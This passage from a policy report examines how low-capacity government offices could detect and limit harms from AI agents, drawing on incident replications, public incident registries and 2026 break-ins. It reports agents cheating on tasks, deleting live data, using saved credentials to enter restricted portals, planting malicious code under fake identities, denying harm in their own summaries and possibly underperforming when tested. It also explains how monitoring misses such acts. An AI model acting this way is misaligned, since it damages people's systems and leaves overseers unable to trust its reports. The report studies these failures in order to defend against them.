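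The plain rule worked best, which suggests that fear of detection was not the main reason. Ghosh also gave the model a tool that its instructions falsely described as unrecorded. A model trying to avoid detection could have cheated through that tool, but this model cheated on only 4 of the 60 tasks and never used the tool to do so. The experiment was too small to rule out a partial shift towards that tool, and it tested deterrence on only one model. Still, the results suggest that operators should state their rules clearly before they rely on threats.

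If a one-sentence notice reduced harmful actions at the weak operator in the same proportion as cheating fell, from 22 tasks to 6, the operator's 61 undetected harms would fall to about 17. There is no evidence, however, that the effect carries over to office work, to honest mistakes or to an agent with aims of its own. *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) found that several leading models broke explicit rules under announced surveillance when they faced an impossible goal, and that the rate varied greatly between models. The paper acknowledges that its set-up was artificial, but the result is enough to show that a notice cannot replace permission limits.

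A notice with no review behind it may also lose its effect. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses a mathematical model of large groups to study the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents believed that someone would scrutinise their transcripts, yet they saw others attack for days without consequences. The mathematical model does not include learning, but the paper argues that such agents would lower their estimate of the risk, so deterrence erodes unless agents sometimes see misbehaviour being detected. A low-capacity operator can issue the notice but would struggle to detect misbehaviour.

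### Values that nobody has measured

An office can estimate some of the formula's values itself. It can estimate l by performing known actions and checking whether they appear in the log, and r by counting flags and reviews. Developers publish test scores that correspond to f, but usually for programming and seldom for work like a pension office's. A monitor's score also applies only to the activity it monitors, and coverage can be incomplete. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, Anthropic said that it had only then extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading agents.

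Much less is known about k. The nearest figure is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands when asked for approval. If the strong operator's reviewers did no better, its undetected harms would rise from about 3 to 7. However, the testers were approving commands in the middle of a programming task rather than examining flagged cases afterwards, and they were not working on their own projects.

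No one has measured p for an agent in a low-capacity public body, or how often the safeguards there fail together. The outsiders' share, e, is especially hard to measure because that requires knowing about harms that everyone missed. Statisticians sometimes estimate an unseen total from the overlap between two separate searches. If an office found 20 harms, outsiders found 10, and 2 were on both lists, the total would be about 100, assuming the searches were independent. The weak operator finds only 2 of its 70 harms, so the two lists would usually have no overlap, and it could not estimate how many harms it was missing.

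D is easier to measure as a whole than step by step. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws among an agent's actions and counting how many get past both monitors and reviewers. US airport security already tests screeners this way by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiners already know. Outside testers have run such exercises on AI companies' monitor models, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers. They warn that people who suspect a test may be more alert than usual, which would inflate the estimate of D.

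A ministry could do this on a small scale by adding 20 harmless but plainly wrong actions to a copy of its records and passing them through its normal checks. If nobody noticed any of them, D would very probably be below 14%.

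## Controlled tests of agents with and without safeguards

A ministry would struggle to measure how often its own agent causes harm. Researchers can measure this more easily in a laboratory by running an agent on the same task with and without one hazard and comparing the results. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* describes a system called ROGUE-AI, which four researchers at Texas A&M University used to make such comparisons in November 2026. Their results are relevant to two values in the formula: the chance that an action causes harm (p) and the share of harms that safeguards block (b).

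### How the study rebuilt real incidents

AI agents did most of the work. They gathered 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and checked each against the most detailed source they could open. A few failed this check, including a report that an agent had deleted a Swedish television series; the broadcaster attributed the deletion to human error. The agents then built 108 replications of 96 incidents, and a model from a different company reviewed each replication.

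Each replication imitates the original situation offline, with invented data. All but two replications have at least one matched control, a copy that should lack only the hazard named in the original report. If an agent causes harm in the replication but not in the control, the hazard is very probably the reason. Ordinary code checks for harm by inspecting files, databases, payments and sent messages, because agents often describe their own actions wrongly.

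The study's main example comes from July 2025, when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr. The agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and after the user had repeatedly told it to ask permission first.

In the replication, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search for company executives in a demonstration app, and the agent's instructions mention the freeze. The agent changes the code and then runs the app's tests to check the repair, as most programmers would. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives from scratch. Because the tests and the live site share a database, as the project's notes mention, this step deletes 1,206 live records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database and the live records survive.

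Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Results varied a lot between models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna kept the records in all 60 repeats. When the researchers ran the replication in two commercial coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the agents asked for permission because of the freeze.

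Any office that tests software on its live database faces the same hazard, which is probably more common in rural ministries than in central banks.

### How often agents repeated the mistakes

The researchers tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, usually running each model three times in every version of a replication. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard present and in at most 1% of control sessions.

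Every replication starts from a situation that has already gone wrong once, so these rates don't measure how often agents err in everyday office work. An office's harm rate also depends on how often its agent meets such a hazard. Suppose an agent causes harm in a quarter of the tasks that contain one. Over 1,000 tasks, the office can expect 5 harms if 2% of the tasks contain a hazard and 50 if 20% do. The earlier comparison of two operators assumed 100 potential harms for each, so it understated the difference between them if the weaker operator also faces more hazards.

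The situation mattered far more than the model. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models explained 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. A poor office may therefore gain more from separating its test and live databases than from paying for a better model. Newer models still seem to avoid some of the mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set.

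The 51 replications without harm do not show that the original reports were false. The researchers later reproduced harm in 39 of them by using older or weaker models, allowing more steps, or restoring details of the original product. That raises the share of replications with harm to 89%, but this figure mainly indicates whether the incidents could have happened as described. The range of 18% to 33% is the better guide to the five models in the main test.

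Of the 199 incidents that met the study's criteria, 72 had caused harm in actual use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common result. The agent had usually acted on the wrong database, folder or account, or taken a drastic step that would have needed approval in a human process. By contrast, 88 of the 89 demonstrations by security researchers involved an attacker, who usually hid instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent would read.

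A ministry that buys protection only against hidden instructions would therefore remain unprotected against the main source of reported harm. However, the count includes only incidents that people notice and publicise, so it may miss attacks in which someone quietly copies records, which are easier to overlook than a deleted database.

In September 2026, Australia began investigating how an OpenAI agent had accessed government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. In a replication of the incident, the models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. A ministry can remove that hazard by giving its agent a browser with no saved sign-ins.

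The researchers also rebuilt the first step of the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents began to coordinate on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. They ran 70 agents, half of which could not finish their task because a decryption key had gone to another agent. When a configuration file listed a shared board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for their key. When the same line listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 agents posted. In another run, 39 of 50 stranded agents posted despite a rule against messaging other workers. That run also included a sentence about scoring that the original report lacks, so the comparison isn't perfect. It still suggests that an operator should remove shared services its agents don't need, because a rule against using them may fail.

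### What each safeguard achieved

The researchers also ran about half of the replications with safeguards taken from the incident reports or from the companies' later fixes. The table gives the lowest and highest share of harmful sessions among the five models. For the middle column, the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to see whether the safeguard still worked.

| Safeguard | Harmful sessions | After a change of form | What an office would need |
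|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 0% to 28% | Too few sessions to judge | Someone to write them |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of allowed actions and spending caps | 2% to 5% | 10% to 43% | Rules that fit its own systems |
| Confirmation by the user | 0% | Not tested | Staff who read and understand each request |
| Data-flow tracking | 0% | 0% to 17% | Engineers, or a supplier that builds it in |

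Of the safeguards an office could set up quickly, user confirmation had the best result. It is quick to set up because coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code already have approval prompts. But the user in the study was a program that approved only actions the task had asked for. In the formula's terms, it reviewed every action and recognised every wrong one. The paid testers in Anthropic's own trial stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The test was also small. Each model caused no harm in 27 sessions, but its true rate of harm could still be about 10%.

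Confirmation can also slow the work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with it and 94 of 234 without any safeguard, although the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without. These totals cover different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. A small ministry could limit the burden by requiring approval only for deletions, payments and other hard-to-reverse steps, which is close to what the researchers recommend.

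Data-flow tracking traces where each piece of information came from and restricts where the agent may send it. With it, GPT-5.6-luna finished 18 of 27 tasks without relying on a reviewer to stay alert. Someone has to build the tracking into the agent's software, so a low-capacity operator would probably get it only from a supplier.

Checks that match the text of an action are automatic and need few resources, but they were much weaker when the same action took another form. They can still catch ordinary mistakes, as Yang's experiments with fixed text patterns also suggest. One simple check was strong against tools that changed after the user had approved them. Agents caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval covered only the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it covered a hash of the tool's description, a short code that changes whenever the description does.

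The researchers tested warnings separately, on the replications that each model most often got wrong. Without a warning, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. When the researchers added a note after every tool output that named both the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests delete the live database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions and the other four models did so in at most 62%. Stating the hazard without its consequence left the rate of harm at 58% to 82%, and repeating the user's rule left it at 67% to 80%. Harm fell to between 17% and 60% when the task named a safe way of doing the job, but a safe method that the task did not mention made little difference.

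A warning takes very little effort to write, but someone must first know about the hazard. An office that knows its tests delete live records should fix the tests. Warnings are more useful for hazards that an office can't remove, such as an old payment system with no test mode. They may also work least well with the kind of model that a state could run without a contract. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the only open-weight model of the five. In 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, the hazard was visible to the agent and no edit the researchers tried, including a late warning, halved the harm.

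For a low-capacity operator, the cheapest good measure is probably to keep live credentials in an account that the agent can't use. The next steps are to require approval for a short list of irreversible actions and to set a few automatic limits.

### Why the results do not cover deliberate harm or detection

Most of the agents that caused harm in the study were trying to do their assigned tasks. Of the 118 harmful sessions where the researchers could identify a cause, 94 happened because the task instructions included the harmful step or because the agent didn't notice the hazard. A warning helps such an agent because it isn't trying to cause harm. An agent with its own aims might already know what the step would do, so a warning might not stop it.

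The closest evidence comes from nine replications in which agents exceeded the scope of their task, with harm rates of 21% to 45%. But each replication took its hazard and task from a known incident, and the study did not test for hidden aims. Three incidents from AI companies' own evaluations never recurred, because nothing in the rebuilt tasks gave the agent a reason to take the harmful step.

The study also did not measure whether an office would notice the harm. Its code was written to check the relevant records and had full access to them, whereas a ministry may not realize that anything is missing. The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. This may not be deception, because an agent that did not detect the hazard may have had no information about what it destroyed. Either way,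 an office that reads only its agent's summaries could miss a third to a half of such harms, or more.

### What it takes to run a test

Running the full set of replications on one model costs between $0.54 and $47 in model fees, and building a new replication costs about $3. Almost any ministry could afford that. These figures exclude people's time, which matters even when most of the work is automated. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 replications, and a set-up error removed 15 more. A tester who did not read the transcripts might have counted the empty replies as safe behaviour.

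*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists what deployment studies must count besides benchmark performance: infrastructure, supervision, correction, integration, maintenance and the consequences of errors. Continuous evaluation also costs more than a single audit. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites an estimate that it can take 10% to 15% of what an organisation spends on running its models. This estimate covers computing but not salaries.

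The ministry would also need a sandbox to run the agent safely on its own system. A standard replication can show that a model is likely to run tests on a shared database, but someone has to examine the ministry's system to find out whether tests there touch live records.

Isolation can fail even for experts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake in tests built by an outside partner had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts. It had already disclosed three break-ins, and it found a fourth only after it began assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts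 for more break-ins.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check their sandboxes before a test, tell the model exactly what it may do, and monitor it in real time, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. These requirements are for dangerous hacking tests, and an agent that sorts permit applications needs less. But an office that could meet them would already have several control layers that low-capacity operators lack.

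Skilled staff are scarce in rich places too. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) calls for agency staff who can buy and test a system, monitor it in use, and decide when to change or retire it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether even the European Union's AI Office has enough expertise in agents, and notes that METR employs 30 people to work on a fairly narrow set of risks. Deep evaluations also take time. METR's study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

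Finally, someone must be able to act on a bad result. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) describes two public-sector projects in which promising systems had problems with approvals, data access and staffing that tests of the technology had not revealed. It adds that guidance on human review gives no way to confirm that qualified reviewers exist and have the authority to overrule the system. A failed test will not stop an agent from being deployed if a minister has already announced it and no official may delay it.

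### Testing for misalignment

A test for accidents has a fairly clear result, because researchers can check whether the records survived. Misalignment is harder to test for, since an agent may behave well only while it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company thinks. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* explains that a model that recognises an evaluation might also underperform on purpose, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce its monitoring.

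The same report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. In October, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

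The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was light, as they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell from that version.

If a leading developer and a specialist evaluator can't determine whether an agent has hidden aims with this much material, a ministry has no realistic chance of certifying that its own agent has none. The ministry can still use tests to find out whether the agent causes ordinary accidents, though a pass wouldn't rule them out. To guard against hidden aims, it has to choose permissions that limit the damage a misaligned agent could do.

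### Why so few public systems get an independent test

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) searched for independent audits of AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments from the past decade, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They found no fully published independent audit of a deployed system in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. The United Kingdom had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024.

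These audits mostly concern prediction systems rather than agents, but they show what local testing can find. Eticas, the authors' organisation, audited a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. The system's accuracy was 0.94 out of 1 on one common measure, but at the threshold that triggered alerts it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had excluded them from its training and testing. Eticas delivered its findings in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never published them.

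Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the main obstacle is funding, because people learn to audit once somebody pays for audits. They point to US securities law in the 1930s, which created the modern financial-audit industry, and to Eticas's work in poorer countries, which small teams did on modest budgets. Thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia Pacific found problems worth fixing in every system, and each made the next cheaper because the templates already existed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their funding.

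This is a plausible account of why testers are scarce, though Eticas sells audits and would benefit from such a rule. The count also reflects publication as much as testing, since Eticas completed two audits that were never published. More importantly, the same paper calls state capacity "the binding constraint" and describes institutions without the mandate or staff to act on a system's output. The two claims are compatible if they refer to different stages. Money can bring in an auditor within months, but an audit grant doesn't give the ministry the staff it needs to repair the fault or switch the system off.

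### Sharing the work

A small ministry need not do all its own testing. A model's developer is best placed to rerun incident replications, because it has full access to the model and can rerun them before every release. But the ministry would then have to trust tests that the developer designed and chose to publish. Galdon Clavell and Magaard raise this concern about a $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation, under which health and education projects in poorer countries may depend on one company for both the model and the benchmarks. A ministry or its funder could reduce the problem by writing a right to independent testing into the contract. Without that right, an auditor may be unable to get access, as Amnesty International was when it tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana.

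AI safety institutes are more independent. The paper puts their average budget at about $10 million, with a few dozen staff each, and their work centres on dangerous abilities in the newest models. Of the eleven members of their international network, only Kenya and Singapore are from the regions the paper covers. The paper argues that none of the institutes has a mandate to examine systems already in use. An institute could still run the ROGUE-AI replications on each major model and publish the results for less than $50 in model fees, so that ministries would not each have to repeat the work. Institutes also have trouble isolating their tests. In August 2026, the UK institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the real internet during one of the institute's tests.

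A regional body could pool resources that single ministries lack, such as engineers, a secure place to run agents, and test cases in local languages. Research communities in Africa, India and Southeast Asia already build language data and models it could use. If one ministry reported an incident in enough detail, the body could also replicate it for all the others. Missing details were a common reason the ROGUE-AI replications failed at first.

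Shared tests will always miss some harms, because so much depends on local conditions. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) found that no benchmark it examined met all its criteria for government use, and that relevance to public-sector work was among the hardest criteria to meet. A model can also pass a test in English but misread a form in a regional language. Even a good regional test would not reveal that an office keeps its only backup on the same drive as its live records.

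The ministry has to find that kind of hazard itself, but it can do much of the checking without running a model. A technician can check whether the test software connects to the live database, which passwords the agent's browser has saved, and whether the agent's account can delete the backups.

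## Public records of agent incidents

In a laboratory, researchers know which records to check for harm, but elsewhere somebody has to notice the harm first. Several public catalogues now collect reports of AI incidents, and they are most useful here for showing who noticed the harm, how, and after how long.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 agent-related events made public between 2022 and early September 2026. They found 602 candidates in incident databases, security advisories, court records, the press and other sources, then merged 115 duplicates. Every record had to have a source they could open and a supporting quotation.

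| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or vendor disclosed a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers gave a demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures without an attacker are the closest to what a ministry might see from its own agent. Almost all of them did real harm, but this doesn't mean that almost all agent errors are harmful, because people usually have little reason to publicly report a near miss, such as an agent almost deleting a database.

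The registry has fields for the type of system, the trigger, the consequences and the repair, but its paper describes no field for who noticed the event or how long it took them to notice. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on whether any safeguard held or failed, so Kumar and colleagues left that question out of their statistics. They add that people seldom report a safeguard that worked.

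Nobody knows how many times agents ran without causing harm, so the registry can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Using it without that number can be badly misleading. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records of fully autonomous generative agents, but in only 8% of those where a person had to approve the agent's actions. This gap is weak evidence for approval prompts, because 23 of the 25 records with approval are demonstrations or disclosed flaws, which almost never involve real harm. In the other two, the harm happened despite the approval step.

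The choice of which incidents to collect also affects the results. In the registry, 34 of the 81 cases (42%) in which a generative agent itself acted and did real harm had no attacker. Among the incidents behind the Texas A&M replications, 62 of 72 (86%) had none. Both collections rely on public reports from overlapping years, so much of the difference may come from what each team chose to count. A ministry could not use either percentage to divide its budget between protecting against attacks and protecting against accidents.

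Kumar and colleagues acknowledge these limits and disclose their employer's business in agent-security products. They compare the registry to NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation. NASA has long warned that reports to that system cannot show how often events happen. The registry is still a good source of cases for testing an agent.

### Incidents that users post

News-based catalogues favour dramatic stories and can take months to add an incident. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, tried to avoid both problems by searching the social network X for posts that included screenshots of AI sessions or links to them. They collected 183,420 transcripts and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

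The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but its 698 incidents also include "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction. It is therefore better evidence that agents disobey in ordinary use than that they hide aims of their own. Some incidents did real damage, including the loss of important files, but none was catastrophic.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The comparison does not adjust for how many people were running agents, so growing use might explain it.

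Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives about 0.4%, but this is not a failure rate, because the search terms selected posts about AI and scheming, and few people post screenshots of sessions where nothing went wrong.

In this collection, users noticed nearly all the incidents while looking at the screen and chose to report them publicly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think a system like theirs could pick up a new incident within minutes. This approach would work poorly for a government office, because an official who posted a screenshot of a benefits case could be breaking privacy rules, and an agent that updates records overnight has no user at the screen.

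### The 72-hour figure

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) labelled 36 failures of AI systems from public records and found a median detection time of 72 hours. Bajaj classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and someone discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

The paper first defines a silent failure as one that takes weeks or months to surface, but its labels evidently follow a looser rule. If all 19 failures labeled silent had taken that long, the median for the 36 would also be weeks or months, not three days. One of the 19 is a change in OpenAI's GPT-4 that developers reported after about a week. Another five are failures of the measuring system itself, which are silent by definition. Without those five, the silent share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

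Bajaj also labeled the incidents alone. A second engineer checked the failure type for 20 incidents and agreed on all of them, but did not check the detection times. Several of the cases do not involve agents. One is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices. In another, a lawyer filed court papers with citations that ChatGPT had invented.

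The difference in detection time between types of failure is more believable than the overall median. When the computers running a model failed, people typically noticed within about two hours because error messages appeared. When the measuring system was at fault, the median was 720 hours, or 30 days. There were only four cases of the first type and five of the second, but the direction of the difference makes sense because an agent that writes a valid but wrong entry in a land register produces no error message.

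A median detection time also leaves out the harms that nobody found. Suppose an office's agent causes 100 harms and people find 30 of them, half within three days. The office could truthfully report a median detection time of three days, even though nobody found the other 70.

### Three discoveries in 2026

Three well-documented cases show in more detail how people discover agent incidents. All three involved capable organisations, and the agents were in training or under test rather than in daily use.

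The first incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval.

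Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas with no connection to the test, spotted the code while looking for software projects to improve his CV, according to a Reuters interview in Carrier Management (2026). He posted a warning, and two accounts run by the agent replied that nothing was wrong. He began to doubt himself but stood by his warning after checking the code with Anthropic's Claude chatbot. The project's maintainer then rejected the code. Demir believed he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

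AISI discovered its own incident through general network monitoring, since it had no monitor built to watch the agents as they worked. On the morning of 28 July, its security team received an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour, then reviewed the records of every run and found the other actions.

The incident's entry in one public catalogue shows how much such catalogues depend on the press. AISI published its account on 4 August, but OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an entry in an online incident monitor, is dated 20 August, the day of the Reuters interview. Its AI-generated summary also wrongly describes a British government lab as the AI's developer, when AISI was only testing another company's model.

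OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's detection system, which uses language models to sort security signals, picked up the intrusion within days. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it could tell that an AI agent was responsible but did not know which model was involved or who was running it.

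OpenAI gives the operator's side in a technical report. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems started a separate investigation. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably looking at the same incident.

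OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to intervene. An internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the hacking test causing the trouble, but the people on call advised that it did not have to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff took a compromised server offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The logs, flags and reviews were all in place, but the reviewers did not recognise how serious the problem was, and more alerts would not have fixed that.

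Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that in mid-June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines asked for data it was not allowed to have. After being refused, it entered an old portal run by Services Australia, Australia's social services agency, and copied unpublished health statistics and internal files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

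OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, about eight weeks later, when it reviewed what its models had done in training. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a general address for reporting security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

No Australian agency had noticed the intrusion. When the prime minister announced it later in September, the authorities were still investigating why government systems had not detected it, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*. Australia is rich, and its cyber security agency helped write the guidance on agents, so national poverty does not explain the failure. An old portal may get little attention in any country.

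OpenAI has since started monitoring its models live during tests. It told an Australian parliamentary committee that this allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours. If that is typical, live monitoring cuts the delay from months to days, but this is one example, reported by the company itself.

### What outsiders noticed

No monitor watching the agent live raised the alarm in any of the three cases. AISI and OpenAI each found out through ordinary security alerts, and OpenAI found the Australian access by reviewing records. This is mildly encouraging for a ministry that cannot afford a monitor model, because basic network monitoring is older and more widely understood. But network monitoring detects unusual traffic, so it would not flag an agent that cancels the wrong pensions through the normal pension system.

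Outsiders noticed something in two of the three cases, but that share can't be used to estimate how often they notice what operators miss. An incident that both miss never enters the public record, so outsiders found every recorded incident that the operator missed, whatever their real success rate.

It can be a bad sign when outsiders discover a high share of an operator's known incidents. In the earlier example of two operators, outsiders were worse at noticing harm at the weak operator than at the other one, but they found most of the weak operator's known incidents because its own staff found so few.

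Judging from these cases, outsiders are likely to be useful when the harm reaches someone who is already checking, or who loses something they expected to receive. The malicious code was in a public project where anyone could read it and a maintainer had to approve it. Hugging Face had its own security staff and a detection system already running. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have noticed the copying from the Australian portal, which left the statistics in place and did not stop any citizen's payment.

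Even when people notice an incident, they may not know that an AI agent caused it or who operated the agent. Demir thought he was dealing with a person, and Hugging Face could not name the operator. A citizen whose benefits stop will probably blame a clerk or "the system", and the complaint may never be recorded as an AI incident, even if the ministry corrects the error.

### Why silence from poor countries is weak evidence

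The Agent Incident Registry does not record the country where an incident happened or the language of its source, so nobody can use it to compare rich and poor countries. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on English summaries for some events in other languages. They call this a plausible reason for gaps in coverage, but they cannot measure the gaps without country labels.

Even a catalogue with country labels would miss some harms. A harm is listed only if somebody notices it, connects it to an agent and makes it public where the catalogue's editors will look. The probability of a listing is the product of the probabilities of these steps. Probabilities multiply in the same way across the detection steps inside an office.

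Suppose agents cause 100 harms in each of two countries. The values here are illustrative.

| | Country with strong institutions | Country with weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 40% | 10% |
| They connect it to an agent | 50% | 20% |
| Someone makes it public | 50% | 20% |
| A catalogue finds the report | 90% | 30% |
| Expected records per 100 harms | 9 | 0.12 |

The first country would have about nine records and the second would most likely have none, although their agents did equal harm. Even if agents in the second country caused 1,000 harms, there would be a 30% chance that no catalogue contained any of them. An empty record therefore barely helps to distinguish a safe country from one with hundreds of unrecorded failures.

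Whether a harm becomes public depends partly on the press. The OECD entry on the British case appeared only after a news agency ran the story, which had a student hero and a villain using false names. Journalists are much less likely to cover a wrong entry in a district land register, particularly in a country where few reporters cover technology or can safely criticise a ministry.

Legal duties to report could make up for some of this, but they are new even in rich countries. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that notifying the government was voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November the prime minister accepted every recommendation of the government's review, including that AI companies must report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and promised a regulator that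 can impose penalties. No law has been passed yet, and Infobae notes that the announcement gave no deadlines and did not define when a model counts as out of control. The European Union's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider too slow for an emergency.

The Australian duty, as announced, falls on AI companies. This makes sense for hosted models, whose developers may hold records that the victim lacks, as OpenAI did. It would do little when a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because no company would have the records to search. Unless the law also covers public bodies, the ministry would have to discover its own failure and then choose to publicise it.

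Poor countries may also have less power to get answers from AI companies. At a hearing with company executives, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. A small state that buys few AI services would be less likely to secure such a hearing, and its agencies may not have a working address where a company could send a warning.

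A ministry's lack of reported incidents would be more informative if the ministry also published how many planted errors its checks had caught, how many actions its agent had taken and how many complaints it had received.

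## State audits of access rights and test environments

Government auditors inspect a system's accounts and permissions even when nothing has visibly gone wrong, whereas a catalogue of incidents depends on somebody noticing harm. Audit reports mostly concern human users, but an AI agent would have to work with the same accounts and software. The reports therefore give some idea of which public bodies could enforce permission limits and run a sandbox.

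### What the safeguards need from the software

To limit an agent's access, an office must first give the agent its own account. If the agent uses a clerk's account, the office can't restrict the agent without also restricting the clerk. The software must also have separate permissions for separate actions, so that an account can, for example, view payments but not change them.

A sandbox needs a matching copy of the software, invented records, a network that can't reach the live payment system, and passwords that don't work on that system. Without the last two, a test payment could send real money.

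Old finance and payroll software often makes it difficult to limit an agent's access. Many programs assign permissions by job or by screen, so a clerk who can open the payments screen can do everything on it. Their designers could rely on a supervisor's signature on a paper voucher for further control. Some programs also reach their database through one powerful account and restrict only what staff can do on screen, so an agent connected directly to the database through that account would face no restrictions. An office could add finer permissions by changing the program, but only if somebody still understands it.

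### Counts from 133 Tanzanian bodies

The most detailed counts come from the National Audit Office of Tanzania's *Annual General Report on the audit of the Information Systems* (2026), which covers 133 public bodies in the year to June 2025.

| Weakness | Bodies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to remove or update access when staff left or changed jobs | 92 | 69% |
| No regular review of access rights | 80 | 60% |
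| Changes released without users formally accepting them | 61 | 46% |
| No strong sign-in checks for privileged accounts | 52 | 39% |
| Development, test and live systems poorly separated | 32 | 24% |
| Databases not consistently updated to supported versions | 32 | 24% |
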